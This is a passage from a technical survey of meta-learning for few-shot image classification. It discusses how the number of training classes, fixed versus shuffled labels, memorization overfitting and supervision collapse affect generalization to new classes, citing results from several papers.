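The photographs are harder than the handwriting, and CIFAR-100 is the hardest dataset of all. Its difficulty could explain some of its large held-out error. But difficulty can't easily explain the contrast with the celebrity faces, where the ordinary network does only ten points better than on CIFAR-100 and the Transformer does 53 points better. It also doesn't explain why every meta-learner did better on CASIA than on Omniglot, since CASIA's characters were, if anything, a little harder to learn from scratch.

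The control's figures are noisy. Each is an average of ten runs with a standard error of six to eight points, so the order of Omniglot and CASIA could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also reported the control network's best test score at any point in training, which overstates its performance. Even so, after 800,000 episodes, no meta-learner did better on new CIFAR-100 classes than this network, which had never seen the other 60 classes, and OML did about 17 points worse.

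Lee and colleagues also split the two datasets differently. For Omniglot they held out whole alphabets, so a learner trained on some scripts is tested on characters from others. For CASIA they held out random characters from what is nearly a single script. Chinese characters share many parts, so a learner trained on 6,400 of them has probably seen most of the strokes and components in the other 1,000. A random split raised held-out accuracy on tieredImageNet, and a similar effect could account for a few points of the Transformer's 13.7-point gap on Omniglot.

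The number of classes remains the best single explanation of the pattern, but the datasets also differ in image count, difficulty and the kind of split. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these four factors. A stricter test would use one dataset, training on, say, 60, 600 and 6,000 characters from CASIA, with the same held-out characters each time.

### More classes, or more images of each?

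Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020) ran a similar experiment outside the continual setting in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*. They kept the total number of photographs fixed and varied the number of classes. The practical question is how to spend a labelling budget. A budget for 38,400 photographs, the size of miniImageNet's training set, could cover 600 pictures of each of 64 classes or 60 pictures of each of 640.

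To have enough to choose from, they assembled a pool of 6,000 ImageNet classes with more than 900 photographs each, leaving out the thousand classes from which miniImageNet comes. For each trial they drew a training set from the pool and trained a network as an ordinary classifier on it. Then they froze the network and tested it on few-shot tasks from new classes. With N labelled images z₁ to z_N of a new class, and f for the network's features, the class is represented by

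$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(z_i)}{\lVert f(z_i)\rVert},$$

and each query goes to the class whose w points in the most similar direction. This is close to what a prototypical network does with its support set. The difference is that the features come from plain classification, with no episodes.

The way a fixed number of images was divided into classes had a major effect on accuracy, and the best results usually came at around 60 images per class. Most datasets have far more. MiniImageNet and CIFAR-100 both have 600, and CIFAR-100's 36,000 training images could cover 600 classes instead of 60 if each class had only 60 images. Sbai and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100, though, and the best number may differ for images that small. If the optimum is about 60, dividing the images among thousands of classes with a handful in each would lower accuracy again, so adding classes helps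 only while each class has enough images.

They also changed the number of classes without changing the images. When a dataset had too few classes, they split each class in two along the direction in which its images varied most, and repeated this until they had enough. When it had too many, they merged the classes that looked most alike. In both cases, training on the new labels could produce better features than training on the original ones. This comparison isolates the effect of how the images are divided into classes, because the images, their difficulty and their total number stay the same.

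Sbai and colleagues also tried much larger training sets, testing on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet's test classes. A prototypical network scored 70.3% when trained on 64 random classes from a pool of 6,000, and 85.1% when trained on all 6,000. A plain classifier with the same architecture went from 75.5% to 96.9%. The number of photographs also rose, from 38,400 to about 7.1 million, so these gains can't be credited to the added classes alone.

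The bird tests show that the relevance of the training classes can matter more than the amount of data. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species, and a prototypical network trained on 5,885 photographs of 100 of them scored 87.8% on tasks from 50 of the other species. The same network scored only 68.6% when trained on about 6.8 million photographs from 5,704 general classes, over a thousand times as much data. Sbai and colleagues had removed the 296 classes that most resembled the test birds from this larger set, so it lacked the most relevant classes. The plain classifier scored 90.9% when trained on the general photographs and 90.3% when trained on the birds. A large, varied dataset can therefore make up for missing the relevant classes, but it has to be enormous, and some methods benefit much less from it than others.

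Their work shows that the number of classes affects how well a network handles new classes even when the total number of images is fixed, so class count in the four-dataset comparison is not just a stand-in for the number of images. But Sbai and colleagues did not compare accuracy on held-out tasks with accuracy on training tasks, so their results don't show how the gap changes. Spreading the same images over more classes probably also makes the training tasks harder to fit, in which case the gap would shrink both because held-out accuracy rises and because training accuracy falls. Most of their networks also learned by ordinary classification, and a system that learns how to use a support set, like the Transformer, can fail in more ways.

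By contrast, *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, which Sbai and colleagues single out as the closest earlier study, found that the balance between classes and images per class made little difference. That study mostly transferred features from ImageNet to other datasets and other problems, such as locating objects in a scene. Sbai and colleagues think the change of dataset outweighed the effect of that balance. That seems plausible, and if it is right, the balance matters most when the new classes closely resemble the old ones.

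The same paper also reports that, counterintuitively, classes with unusually varied images did not make better training material. The best features came from classes that were easy to recognise and less varied than average. A wide range of classes looks clearly helpful here, but a wide range of images within each class does not.

### Changing more than the classes

In every test so far, the held-out episodes have differed from the training episodes only in their classes. A system in use will encounter other changes, and a small gap on new classes does not guarantee a small gap under those changes.

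Zhao and Gong tested a change in image style using DomainNet, which has 345 classes of common objects in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. They meta-trained on five styles and tested on the sixth, with image features from a frozen pre-trained network. Mamba performed well despite the change of style, and they count this among the settings where its reliability looks promising. They describe the split by style and don't mention classes, so the learner may well have trained on the same classes in other styles. In that case the experiment tests familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, the reverse of the CIFAR-100 experiment, and its results can't be added to the gaps above.

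Changing the length of the stream shows more clearly how a habit learned in meta-training can fail to carry over. Zhao and Gong meta-trained on ImageNet, with 600 classes for training and 400 held out, and every training stream had 20 classes with five images each. They then tested on longer streams, such as 40 classes with five images each or 20 classes with ten. The Transformer handled these less well than Mamba. Zhao and Gong plotted which support images each query drew on, and at the original length both models picked out images of the right class. On longer streams Mamba still did so, but the Transformer tended either to spread its attention evenly over the whole stream or to fix on particular positions, whatever was in them.

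Zhao and Gong conclude that the Transformer had learned biases towards certain positions, which they also call meta-overfitting. The layout of the training streams could explain this. Every stream held 100 images in blocks of five, so images 1 to 5 always belonged together, as did images 6 to 10. A rule based on position worked in every training episode but fails when the blocks are ten long. Adding classes would not fix this, because a learner could see a hundred thousand classes and still learn the layout if it was the same in every stream. Training on streams of varied length seems a more natural remedy.

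Noise had a similar effect. When five of the 100 support images were corrupted, the Transformer, which had trained only on clean ones, gave those five either far too much weight or almost none. Mamba was much less affected. Weakening the extra training signal that guides attention barely changed the results of the length and noise tests, so that signal is unlikely to be the cause.

Irie and colleagues went furthest from the training data and tested on whole datasets that played no part in meta-training. Their model is a network that rewrites its own weights as it reads a stream. In the simplest case the stream contains the support set of one task, A, followed by that of another, B. Write W_A for the weights after A and W_AB for the weights after both. Meta-training then minimises

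$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) \;-\; \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB}) \;-\; \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB}),$$

where x and y are a query image and its correct label. The first two terms reward learning each task when it arrives. The third asks about A again after B, so it penalises forgetting. Without an objective of this kind, they found, a sequence model forgets earlier tasks in its context much as an ordinary network forgets them in its weights.

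The learned algorithm was meta-trained on miniImageNet, Omniglot and FC-100, and also tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One standard test, Split-MNIST, presents the ten handwritten digits two at a time. In the version that forbids storing old examples, the algorithm beat hand-designed methods and earlier meta-continual learners, including OML and ANML. What it learned in meta-training evidently carried over to a dataset it had never seen.

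It is less clear how much these test datasets differed from the training data. MNIST's digits are handwritten, like Omniglot's characters, and CIFAR-10 consists of the same sort of tiny photographs as FC-100. Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes, doesn't closely resemble any of the training sets and is probably the hardest test of the three. These results also can't be used to measure the gap as the four-dataset comparison can. Classifying ten digits, two at a time, is easy, so a learner could score better on them than on its own training tasks from miniImageNet. That would give a negative gap even if the learner had overfitted. Irie and colleagues also compared their method with continual learners built on large pre-trained models, on harder tests that included CIFAR-100. They present that comparison as showing the current limits of their approach and the need to scale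 it up.

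## Can a meta-learner ignore the examples it is given?

A meta-learner can ignore its examples, and on some sets of training tasks it performs no worse for doing so. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show this in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* with a problem about rotated objects. Each task concerns one object, such as a particular chair. The model sees grey images of the chair and has to predict how far each one is turned from a reference position, called the canonical pose. That position is arbitrary and differs from object to object, so for an unfamiliar chair the model needs the support set, a few images labelled with their correct angles, to work out where zero is.

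The intended solution is to compare the query with the support images. But there are only 50 training objects and they all look different, so a network can learn to recognise each one, store its canonical pose in the weights and work out the angle from the query alone. It then answers every training query correctly without using the support set, which is called memorization overfitting. For a new object, the network has no stored pose and has never learned to find one from labelled images.

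Yin and colleagues also describe a medical example. Each patient is a task, the support set is the patient's record of responses to earlier prescriptions, and the queries are new symptoms to treat. A system that can identify its training patients may store what worked for each one and stop using the records. It would then prescribe well for those patients but badly for new ones.

They define complete memorization as the case where the model ignores the support set, so that

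$$I(\hat{y};\, S \mid x,\, \omega) = 0.$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer, S the support set, x the query and ω everything the outer loop has learned. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, once you know the query and the trained weights, also knowing the support set doesn't help you predict the model's answer.

Zero mutual information on the training tasks does not prove memorization, though. If every image always has the same correct label and a prototypical network gets all its training queries right, its answer to a given query never varies. The mutual information is then zero, even though the network computed each answer from the support set. The practical test is to remove or alter the support set and check whether the answers change.

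### When one fixed model can solve every task

Memorization works only if a single fixed model can solve all the training tasks. When no such model exists, the tasks are mutually exclusive. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives a minimal example. One task is to output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the other reverses the labels. No fixed model can do both, so a learner has to check the support set to find out which task it faces. The pose tasks are not mutually exclusive, because every image belongs to one object and has one correct angle.

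Reshuffling the labels in each episode, as Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues did in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016), makes classification tasks mutually exclusive. A small case shows how. Take four classes (owl, teapot, lemon and violin) and 2-way tasks. In the simplest version, owl is always 1 and teapot 2 in one task, and lemon is always 1 and violin 2 in the other. A fixed model solves both tasks by answering 1 for owls and lemons and 2 for teapots and violins. Rajendran and colleagues compare this version with two others, in which the labels are reshuffled within the same pairs or the pairs are also redrawn. The table adds a fourth version, where the pairs change but each class keeps its label:

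| Pairs | Labels | Distinct pairs | Distinct tasks | Can one fixed model solve them all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Redrawn | Fixed | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Fixed | Reshuffled | 2 | 4 | No |
| Redrawn | Reshuffled | 6 | 12 | No |

With everything redrawn, there are four choices for label 1 and three for label 2, which makes 12 tasks. The versions with fixed labels and reshuffled labels both have four tasks, but a model can solve only the fixed-label version by memorization.

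A large number of tasks does not prevent memorization. Yin and colleagues gave each of 1,200 Omniglot characters one permanent label out of 20 and recombined the characters into 20-way tasks. If 60 characters share each label, there are 60²⁰ possible tasks, a 36-digit number. One classifier that maps each character to its permanent label solves all of them.

The same thing can happen without images. Rajendran and colleagues took ten separate stretches of the number line between −5 and 5 and assigned a different sine wave to each. The task is to predict the height of the wave at a point x, given some other points on it. Since x alone determines which wave applies, a single curve covering all ten stretches fits every training task. Plain MAML memorized the waves. It could still learn new ones to some extent, because the problem is so simple, but it adapted better and faster when training also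 included each wave at randomly shifted heights.

### Two ways to fail on new classes

A learner can use its support set and still meta-overfit, a problem Rajendran and colleagues call "learner overfitting". The inner loop extracts useful information from the support sets of training tasks, but in a way that fails on new classes. This problem can occur whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive. Rajendran and colleagues compare it to ordinary overfitting, with whole tasks in place of examples.

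Both failures produce a low training error and a high held-out error, so the gap cannot tell them apart. With MAML, a third measurement can. Score the starting weights on the queries before any gradient step on the support set, then score them again afterwards:

| | Training tasks, before adaptation | Training tasks, after adaptation | Held-out tasks, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization overfitting | High | High | Low |
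| Learner overfitting | Near chance | High | Low |
| Successful meta-learning | Near chance | High | High |

A model that answers correctly before seeing any labelled examples must have stored the answers. In Yin and colleagues' fixed-label Omniglot test, plain MAML scored 99.2% before adaptation, compared with 5% for guessing.

Rajendran and colleagues plotted these scores for MAML on miniImageNet with fixed groups of classes and fixed labels. All the runs overfitted. In one, accuracy on training tasks was high even before adaptation, which indicates memorization. In another, it rose considerably with adaptation, so the model was using the support set, but accuracy on new classes was still poor. These two runs differed only in their random seed. Both solutions achieve a low training loss, and the loss does not favour the one that uses the support set. A researcher who trains once and checks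 for memorization could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

Fixed labels do not always lead to memorization either. Yin and colleagues found that plain MAML scored only 21.0% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks before adaptation, which is about chance level.

Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, add a check based on the weights. When MAML memorizes, its adapted weights for different tasks end up close to one another and to the initial weights, since a model that already produces the right answers needs little adaptation.

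A score slightly above chance before the first example needs careful interpretation. Santoro and colleagues showed their network a sequence of images from five new classes, asking for a label each time and then giving the correct one. The network labelled the first image of a class correctly 36.4% of the time, although it had not yet been given that class's label and guessing would give 20%. It seems to have worked by elimination, since it was less likely to choose a label already taken by another class when an image matched nothing in memory. People given the same test scored 34.5% and described a similar strategy.

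Prototypical networks cannot ignore the support set, because they need it to compute the prototypes they use to answer. Memorization overfitting, in which a learner ignores its examples, therefore cannot explain the 76.6-point gap that the prototypical network had on CIFAR-100 in Lee and colleagues' four-dataset comparison.

### What fixed labels cost

Yin and colleagues compared plain MAML with a version that penalises information stored in the weights. All the tasks could be solved by one fixed model, and the scores come from held-out tasks:

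| Test | Plain MAML | MAML with the penalty | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot (accuracy) | 7.8% | 83.3% | 5% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot (accuracy) | 26.3% | 43.6% | 20% |
| Object pose (mean squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 | 8.33 |

On Omniglot, plain MAML did little better than guessing on new characters. With the penalty, its accuracy before adaptation fell from 99.2% to 5.0%, which is chance, so the starting weights no longer encoded the answers. The miniImageNet score of 43.6% is about five points below the 48.7% that Finn and colleagues reported for MAML with shuffled labels. Shuffling is simpler than the penalty where it is possible, and apparently at least as good.

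The pose errors use a scale on which a full turn is 10 units. The 8.33 in the last column is the expected error of a model that always answers 5, if the angles are spread evenly.

Rajendran and colleagues took standard benchmarks and removed the shuffling. Their experiments separate the effect of changing labels from the effect of changing which classes appear together. The numbers of tasks below are simple arithmetic. The 64 training classes of miniImageNet make at most 12 separate groups of five, each group has 120 possible orders, and drawing five classes freely gives about 915 million ordered tasks. The scores are accuracies on 5-way 1-shot tasks from new classes:

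| Groups | Labels | Ordered tasks | MAML | Prototypical network | Matching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 12 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Fixed | Reshuffled | 1,440 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Redrawn | Reshuffled | 915 million | 46.0% | 37.2% | 39.8% |

For MAML, reshuffling the labels within the same 12 groups added 12.5 points, and redrawing the groups added another 3.3. Rajendran and colleagues conclude that the order of the labels matters more. The results were similar on a small set of photographs of objects in a robot hand, where the task is telling whether an object is the right way round. Accuracy on 2-way tasks rose from 72.5% with everything fixed to 79.8% with reshuffled labels and 83.1% with redrawn groups.

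The other two methods are matching networks, which compare the query with each support image, and prototypical networks, which compare it with each class average. Neither comparison depends on the number assigned to a class, so reshuffling the labels had no effect. Redrawing the groups added 4.7 points for one method and 6.0 for the other.

In the table, the fixed groups hurt the two comparison methods, but the fixed labels did not. If owls only ever appear beside the same four classes, the network needs only the features that separate owls from those four. This is learner overfitting, and it arises from too little variety in the training tasks. The table therefore seems to support a narrower claim than that of Rajendran and colleagues, who take these drops as evidence that tasks with fixed labels harm any method that trains a model and a way of learning together.

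Two reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, thought the classification experiments added little to what Yin and colleagues had shown. That seems a little harsh, since only these experiments show the separate effects of labels and groups.

### Limiting what the weights can store

Shuffling is not always an option. For example, randomly reassigning prescriptions to symptoms would make a medical problem useless. Yin and colleagues therefore leave the tasks unchanged and penalize memorization.

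In their method, the weights that turn a query into an answer are no longer single numbers. Each has a mean μ and a spread σ, both learned, and the network draws a value at random every time it uses the weight. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss on the queries} \;+\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,r(\omega)\big).$$

Here q is the learned distribution of these weights and r is a fixed reference distribution that contains nothing about the training tasks. D_KL measures how far q has moved from r, and β sets the price of moving. The same term appears in a bound that Yin and colleagues prove on the error on new tasks. With a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 as the reference, one weight costs

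$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. To store 50 canonical poses, the network needs many weights with precise values. Precise values require a small σ, which makes the last term large. The weights that extract information from the support set are not penalized. If β is high enough, reading a pose from the support set gives a lower loss than storing it.

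Ordinary weight decay penalizes only the size of a weight, in proportion to μ². For a small but precise weight with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the μ² term in the formula above contributes 0.005, while the full penalty is about 4.1. Weight decay would therefore do little to stop the network from keeping this weight and whatever information it holds. It also usually applies to every weight, so it can weaken the part of the network that uses the support set as much as the part that memorizes.

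Yin and colleagues tested the difference on the pose problem with a conditional neural process (CNP). A CNP encodes each labelled support image, combines the codes into one summary, and feeds it to a second network along with the query. It can memorize by ignoring the summary. The plain CNP had an error of 8.48, no better than always answering 5. Weight decay reduced the error to 6.86, and the information penalty reduced it to 2.89.

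They also propose a version that limits the information flowing through the network's activations instead of its weights. This version can fail to prevent memorization, because a network that has memorized a chair's pose needs to pass on only the final angle, and a fairly narrow channel can carry that one number.

### One random change for the support and query labels

Rajendran and colleagues change the data instead. Their meta-augmentation keeps the images and, within each episode, applies the same random change to the support and query labels. Ordinary data augmentation changes only the images, so a model can still memorize which label goes with which image.

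In the pose problem, the change is a shift added to every label in the episode. Suppose two support images of a chair have the angles 2.0 and 5.5, and the query's angle is 7.0. If the shift drawn for the episode is 0.5, the support labels become 2.5 and 6.0, and the correct answer becomes 7.5. A model that has stored the chair's pose will still answer 7.0. To answer 7.5, it has to infer the shift from the support labels. Rajendran and colleagues compare the shift to an encryption key that the learner can recover only from the support set.

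Their theorem says how much information this forces the learner to extract. Let ε be the random change, independent of the data, and let y′ = g(ε, y) be the altered label. If each pair (x, y′) could have come from only one combination of ε, x and y, then

$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\varepsilon).$$

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label once the image is known. Because ε is independent of the data, the probability of (x, y′) is the probability of ε times the probability of (x, y). The entropies therefore add, giving H(X, Y′) = H(X, Y) + H(ε), and subtracting H(X) from both sides proves the result.

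In the pose problem, the image determines the original label, so H(Y | X) is zero. Shifting the label by one of four equally likely amounts raises H(Y | X) to two bits, which the learner has to get from the support set.

The theorem does not cover label shuffling. If lemon's label changes from 2 to 4, any of 24 reorderings of the five labels could have caused it, so the condition fails. Rajendran and colleagues give a separate argument for this case. After shuffling, all five labels are equally likely for any image, so the entropy of the label given the image rises from zero to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, the maximum for five labels. This is less than the 6.9 bits needed to specify one of the 120 reorderings.

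One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that more entropy cannot be sufficient for good generalization. Giving every image its own random label would also raise the entropy, but it would leave nothing to learn. The reviewer is right that entropy alone is not enough. The augmentation is useful because it applies the same change throughout the episode, so the learner can infer it from the support set.

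The published paper includes an experiment on how much entropy helps. On the pose problem, plain MAML did best with two possible shifts (one bit), and MAML with Yin and colleagues' random weights did best with four. Adding more shifts made both methods worse. With shifts drawn from a continuous range, the gap between training and held-out error shrank, but the model no longer fitted its training tasks well and its held-out error rose.

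The theorem also does not guarantee good performance on new objects. A model could store all 50 canonical poses and use the support set only to identify which of four small shifts applies. This would satisfy the two-bit requirement but help little with a new object, whose pose could be anywhere in the full turn. In experiments, augmentation with shifts of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 reduced MAML's held-out error from 3.74 to 2.34, but the theorem does not predict this improvement.

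### Why did fixed labels do so little harm in one Omniglot test?

Rajendran and colleagues also trained MAML on Omniglot with fixed groups and fixed labels, and it scored 98.1% on new characters. With everything redrawn, it scored 98.7%. Yin and colleagues had reported 7.8% for fixed labels on the same dataset. Pan and colleagues later ran a third version, with a result in between:

| | Yin and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
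|---|---|---|---|
| Task format | 20-way 1-shot | 5-way 1-shot | 20-way 1-shot |
| Training characters | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Groups of characters | Redrawn | Fixed | Fixed |
| Accuracy from guessing | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| MAML, fixed labels | 7.8% | 98.1% | 22.5% |

Yin and colleagues used the same number of characters, so the amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation, although Rajendran and colleagues suggest that a learner can avoid memorization if it has enough. The fixed groups do not explain it either. They make the training tasks less varied, which should lower the score, and Pan and colleagues also used them and got 22.5%.

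The choice of snapshot probably matters more. Rajendran and colleagues scored their model on validation characters every 1,000 steps and tested the best snapshot. Pan and colleagues plotted validation accuracy during training, and it rose at first, then fell as the model began to memorize. When accuracy follows that curve, early stopping selects a model that still uses its support set, while testing at the end of training evaluates a model that no longer does.

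However, early stopping only helps if training produces a good snapshot at some point. Rajendran and colleagues followed the same procedure on miniImageNet and got only 30.2%. Omniglot's 1,200 characters make 240 groups of five, compared with 12 groups on miniImageNet, and pen strokes are easier to compare than photographs. MAML may therefore learn a useful way to adapt before memorization dominates on Omniglot, but not on miniImageNet.

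The task format is another possible explanation, since separating five characters is much easier than separating 20. Data augmentation may also have differed. Yin and colleagues used none, while Rajendran and colleagues reused the datasets from the original MAML code. If those datasets included rotated characters as extra classes, a common practice since Santoro and colleagues, the model trained on them had more to memorize.

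No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Running Yin and colleagues' version and recording the full validation curve would show fairly quickly whether early stopping is the main cause. Until then, 7.8% is best read as how badly fixed labels can perform on Omniglot, not their typical result.

Memory-based learners are vulnerable too. Pan and colleagues trained a network like Santoro and colleagues' on 5-way Omniglot tasks and got 45% accuracy with shuffled labels and 23% with fixed ones. Their remedy, which rewards the model for responding differently to different tasks, raised the fixed-label accuracy to 59%. For MAML on 20-way tasks, it raised accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4%. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024), for example, also starts from classes whose labels never change.

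### How much of the pose result comes from the penalty?

The pose experiment has a different weakness, a badly tuned baseline. Yin and colleagues trained plain MAML with weight decay and got an error of 5.39. When Rajendran and colleagues switched the weight decay off, the error fell to 3.74. If memorization had been the baseline's only problem, loosening this constraint should have increased the error. They conclude that the weight decay was too strong for the model to fit its training tasks properly. Removing it was therefore enough to achieve slightly more than half of the improvement credited to the information penalty, which was from 5.39 to 2.26.

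Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022), in *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*, repeated the comparison on the same kind of data, with 50 training objects and 15 new ones. The table gives the held-out errors that each group measured. Rajendran and colleagues' figure for plain MAML is the one without weight decay:

| Method | Yin and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
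|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 3.74 | 1.69 |
| MAML with information penalty | 2.26 | 2.41 | 1.90 |
| MAML with shifted labels | – | 2.34 | 1.02 |
| CNP | 8.48 | – | 5.28 |
| CNP with information penalty | 2.89 | – | 2.96 |
| CNP with shifted labels | – | 2.51 | 1.98 |

The benefit of the penalty held up well for the CNP, where Gao and colleagues' 2.96 is close to the original 2.89. For MAML, the penalty helped less as the plain version improved, and it made no clear difference in Gao and colleagues' runs (1.69 against 1.90, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.27).

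It is also uncertain which part of the method reduces the error. When Rajendran and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the information penalty but keeps the random weights, the error was 2.8, compared with 2.41 with the penalty. The runs without the penalty varied so much, with a standard deviation of 0.73, that this difference could be due to chance. Most of the drop from 3.74 may come from the noise in the weights rather than the penalty. Their best result, 1.61, combined random weights with shifted labels and no penalty.

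Gao and colleagues warn that people have drawn wrong conclusions from this benchmark about which methods are best. Its training set is very small, and its error measure ignores the fact that angles wrap around, so a model that answers 359° when the correct answer is 0° scores worse than one that answers 180°. On a larger set of rotated objects, with error measured properly in degrees, the penalty reduced MAML's error from 25.3° to 13.2°. They also found that β needs careful tuning, and the values they chose for the small and large datasets differ by a factor of a thousand. Shifted labels improved both kinds of model in every pose test in the table, so they are the safer first choice when the labels allow it.

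## Why do few training classes widen the gap even when labels are shuffled?

The learners in the four-dataset comparison did badly on new CIFAR-100 classes. This seems strange, because shuffled labels force a learner to use its support set, and 60 training classes can make about 4 quadrillion different sets of 20. Even the prototypical network, which can't classify a query without its support set, had a gap of 77 points.

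These learners used the examples they got, but in a way that suited only the classes they had trained on. The huge number of episodes did little to prevent this, because every episode reused the same 60 classes.

### Counting classes instead of episodes

Two random sets of 20 classes out of 60 have 6.7 classes in common on average, and only about one pair in 30,000 has none. At most three episodes can be completely separate, since three sets of 20 use up all 60 classes.

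A short calculation shows how little the extra episodes add. Take a fixed network that has not trained on these classes, and suppose that its error varies from class to class with variance σ². An episode's error is the average over its N classes. Now average over M random episodes built from a pool of C classes, and use the result to estimate the network's error on classes in general. The variance of that estimate is

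$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{N} - \frac{1}{C}\right)\right].$$

More episodes shrink the second term but do not change the first. With C = 60 and N = 20, three random episodes are equivalent to 36 independently chosen classes, and 100 episodes are equivalent to 59. The other 799,900 episodes of a training run can raise that number to at most 60.

The problem is worse in training because the outer loop keeps adjusting the network to the same classes. Over 800,000 episodes, each pair of CIFAR-100 classes appears in the same episode about 86,000 times. For CASIA's 6,356 training characters, the figure is between seven and eight, and most pairs of celebrities in MS-Celeb-1M never appear together.

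Hieu and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, prove a result of the same form for contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of one class close together and images of different classes far apart. Each training item is a tuple, made of two images from one class and several from others. Earlier theory assumed independent tuples, but in practice people build them from a fixed pool of labelled images and use each image many times. A pool of n images contains at most n/m independent tuples of m images, rounded down. Hieu and Ledent bound the excess error, meaning the error beyond the best that the network could achieve, by a quantity of order

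$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where M is the number of tuples and Ñ grows with the size of the pool. Drawing more tuples shrinks only the second term. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also counts labelled images, not tuples, as the sample size. Hieu and Ledent keep the classes fixed and recycle images, so their theorem does not cover held-out classes. Episodes recycle classes in much the same way, though, and the analogy suggests that the number of classes sets a floor that no number of episodes can lower.

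### Features that training never rewards

The sampling argument explains why good results on 60 classes are weak evidence about other classes, but not what goes wrong inside the network. The outer loop strengthens a feature only if it helps separate the training classes, as in the earlier example of fruit and grey cars.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 pairs of classes can be told apart only by surface texture. Sixty classes make 1,770 pairs, so there is probably no such pair among them, and representing texture doesn't help the network. CASIA's characters make 20 million pairs. If a feature of pen strokes were necessary just as rarely, about 2,000 of those pairs could be told apart only by that feature.

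Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call the resulting loss "supervision collapse". In their account, a network keeps whatever identifies an image's training class and discards the rest, including information that could separate new classes. They trained a prototypical network on 712 ImageNet classes, and it scored 46.4% on tasks from held-out ImageNet classes, where guessing would give about 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on all the ImageNet classes scored 84.2% on new photographs of those classes when choosing among the same options.

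Lost features account for only part of that 38-point difference. Some of it would remain even with perfect features, because the ordinary classifier had learned each class from its full set of training photographs, while the prototypical network had only a support set.

They tested the features more directly with a nearest-neighbour search. For each of 1,000 photographs from 130 test classes, they found the nine closest images in the network's feature space, searching 130 photographs of every training and test class. Only 5% of the neighbours came from the right class. This is about forty times the rate expected by chance, so the features carried some information about new classes, but not much. For 55.3% of the photographs, at least two of the nine neighbours came from a single training class, which is always a wrong match. Only 34.1% had any neighbour from the right class.

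Some of the network's matches were odd. It placed a knot near several gila monsters, a bassoon near letter openers, and a screw near buckeyes (a kind of nut), both single ones and a pile. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network had learned some image pattern that groups all buckeye photographs together, however different they look, and that the screw happened to share it.

Their usual prototypical network returned almost random neighbours even for training classes, because its training episodes contained only similar classes and it had never been trained to distinguish an insect from a car. To make the test fair, they retrained it on random mixtures of classes and replaced a component that let images in the same batch influence one another. Neighbours for training classes then became much better, while those for test classes stayed poor. This contrast is the best evidence for supervision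 collapse, since the network and the search method were the same for both.

However, the test classes were unusually remote, because all of them were devices and the training set contained none. Also, 712 classes is not a small number. The experiment shows how a network can lose useful features, but not that it loses more of them when trained on fewer classes.

A second experiment addresses that question more directly. In half of the training episodes, Doersch and colleagues treated every photograph as its own class, so the network had to match two altered copies of the same picture and tell them from all the others. This adds many classes but no photographs. The share of test photographs with two or more neighbours from one wrong training class fell from 55.3% to 43.3%, and the share with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. Altering the pictures in the same way without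 giving them separate labels lowered accuracy on almost every test dataset. The extra distinctions, rather than the extra variety of pictures, therefore seem to have preserved the features.

Tight clusters are not harmful in themselves. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, use them to explain why ordinary classifiers often do well on new classes. They measure how tightly a feature map f clusters class i, compared with its distance from class j, by

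$$V_f(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(i)}{\lVert \mu_f(i) - \mu_f(j)\rVert^2},$$

where μ is the centre of a class in feature space and Var is the spread around it. This ratio falls towards zero on the training classes as training goes on. Galanti and colleagues treat the classes themselves as independent draws from one distribution, and prove an upper bound on the few-shot error on new classes. The bound is small when the network clusters its training classes tightly and has trained on enough classes with enough images of each.

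The two accounts are compatible if the number of classes determines which one applies. A network that packs thousands of classes into separate tight clusters probably needs features that cluster most new classes too. With 60 classes, many accidental combinations of features are enough to produce such clusters. The theory can't establish the number of classes at which this changes, because Galanti and colleagues describe their bounds as "typically loose", and the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) warns that such a bound can be very large even when the actual error on new classes is small.

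### A missing feature in three dimensions

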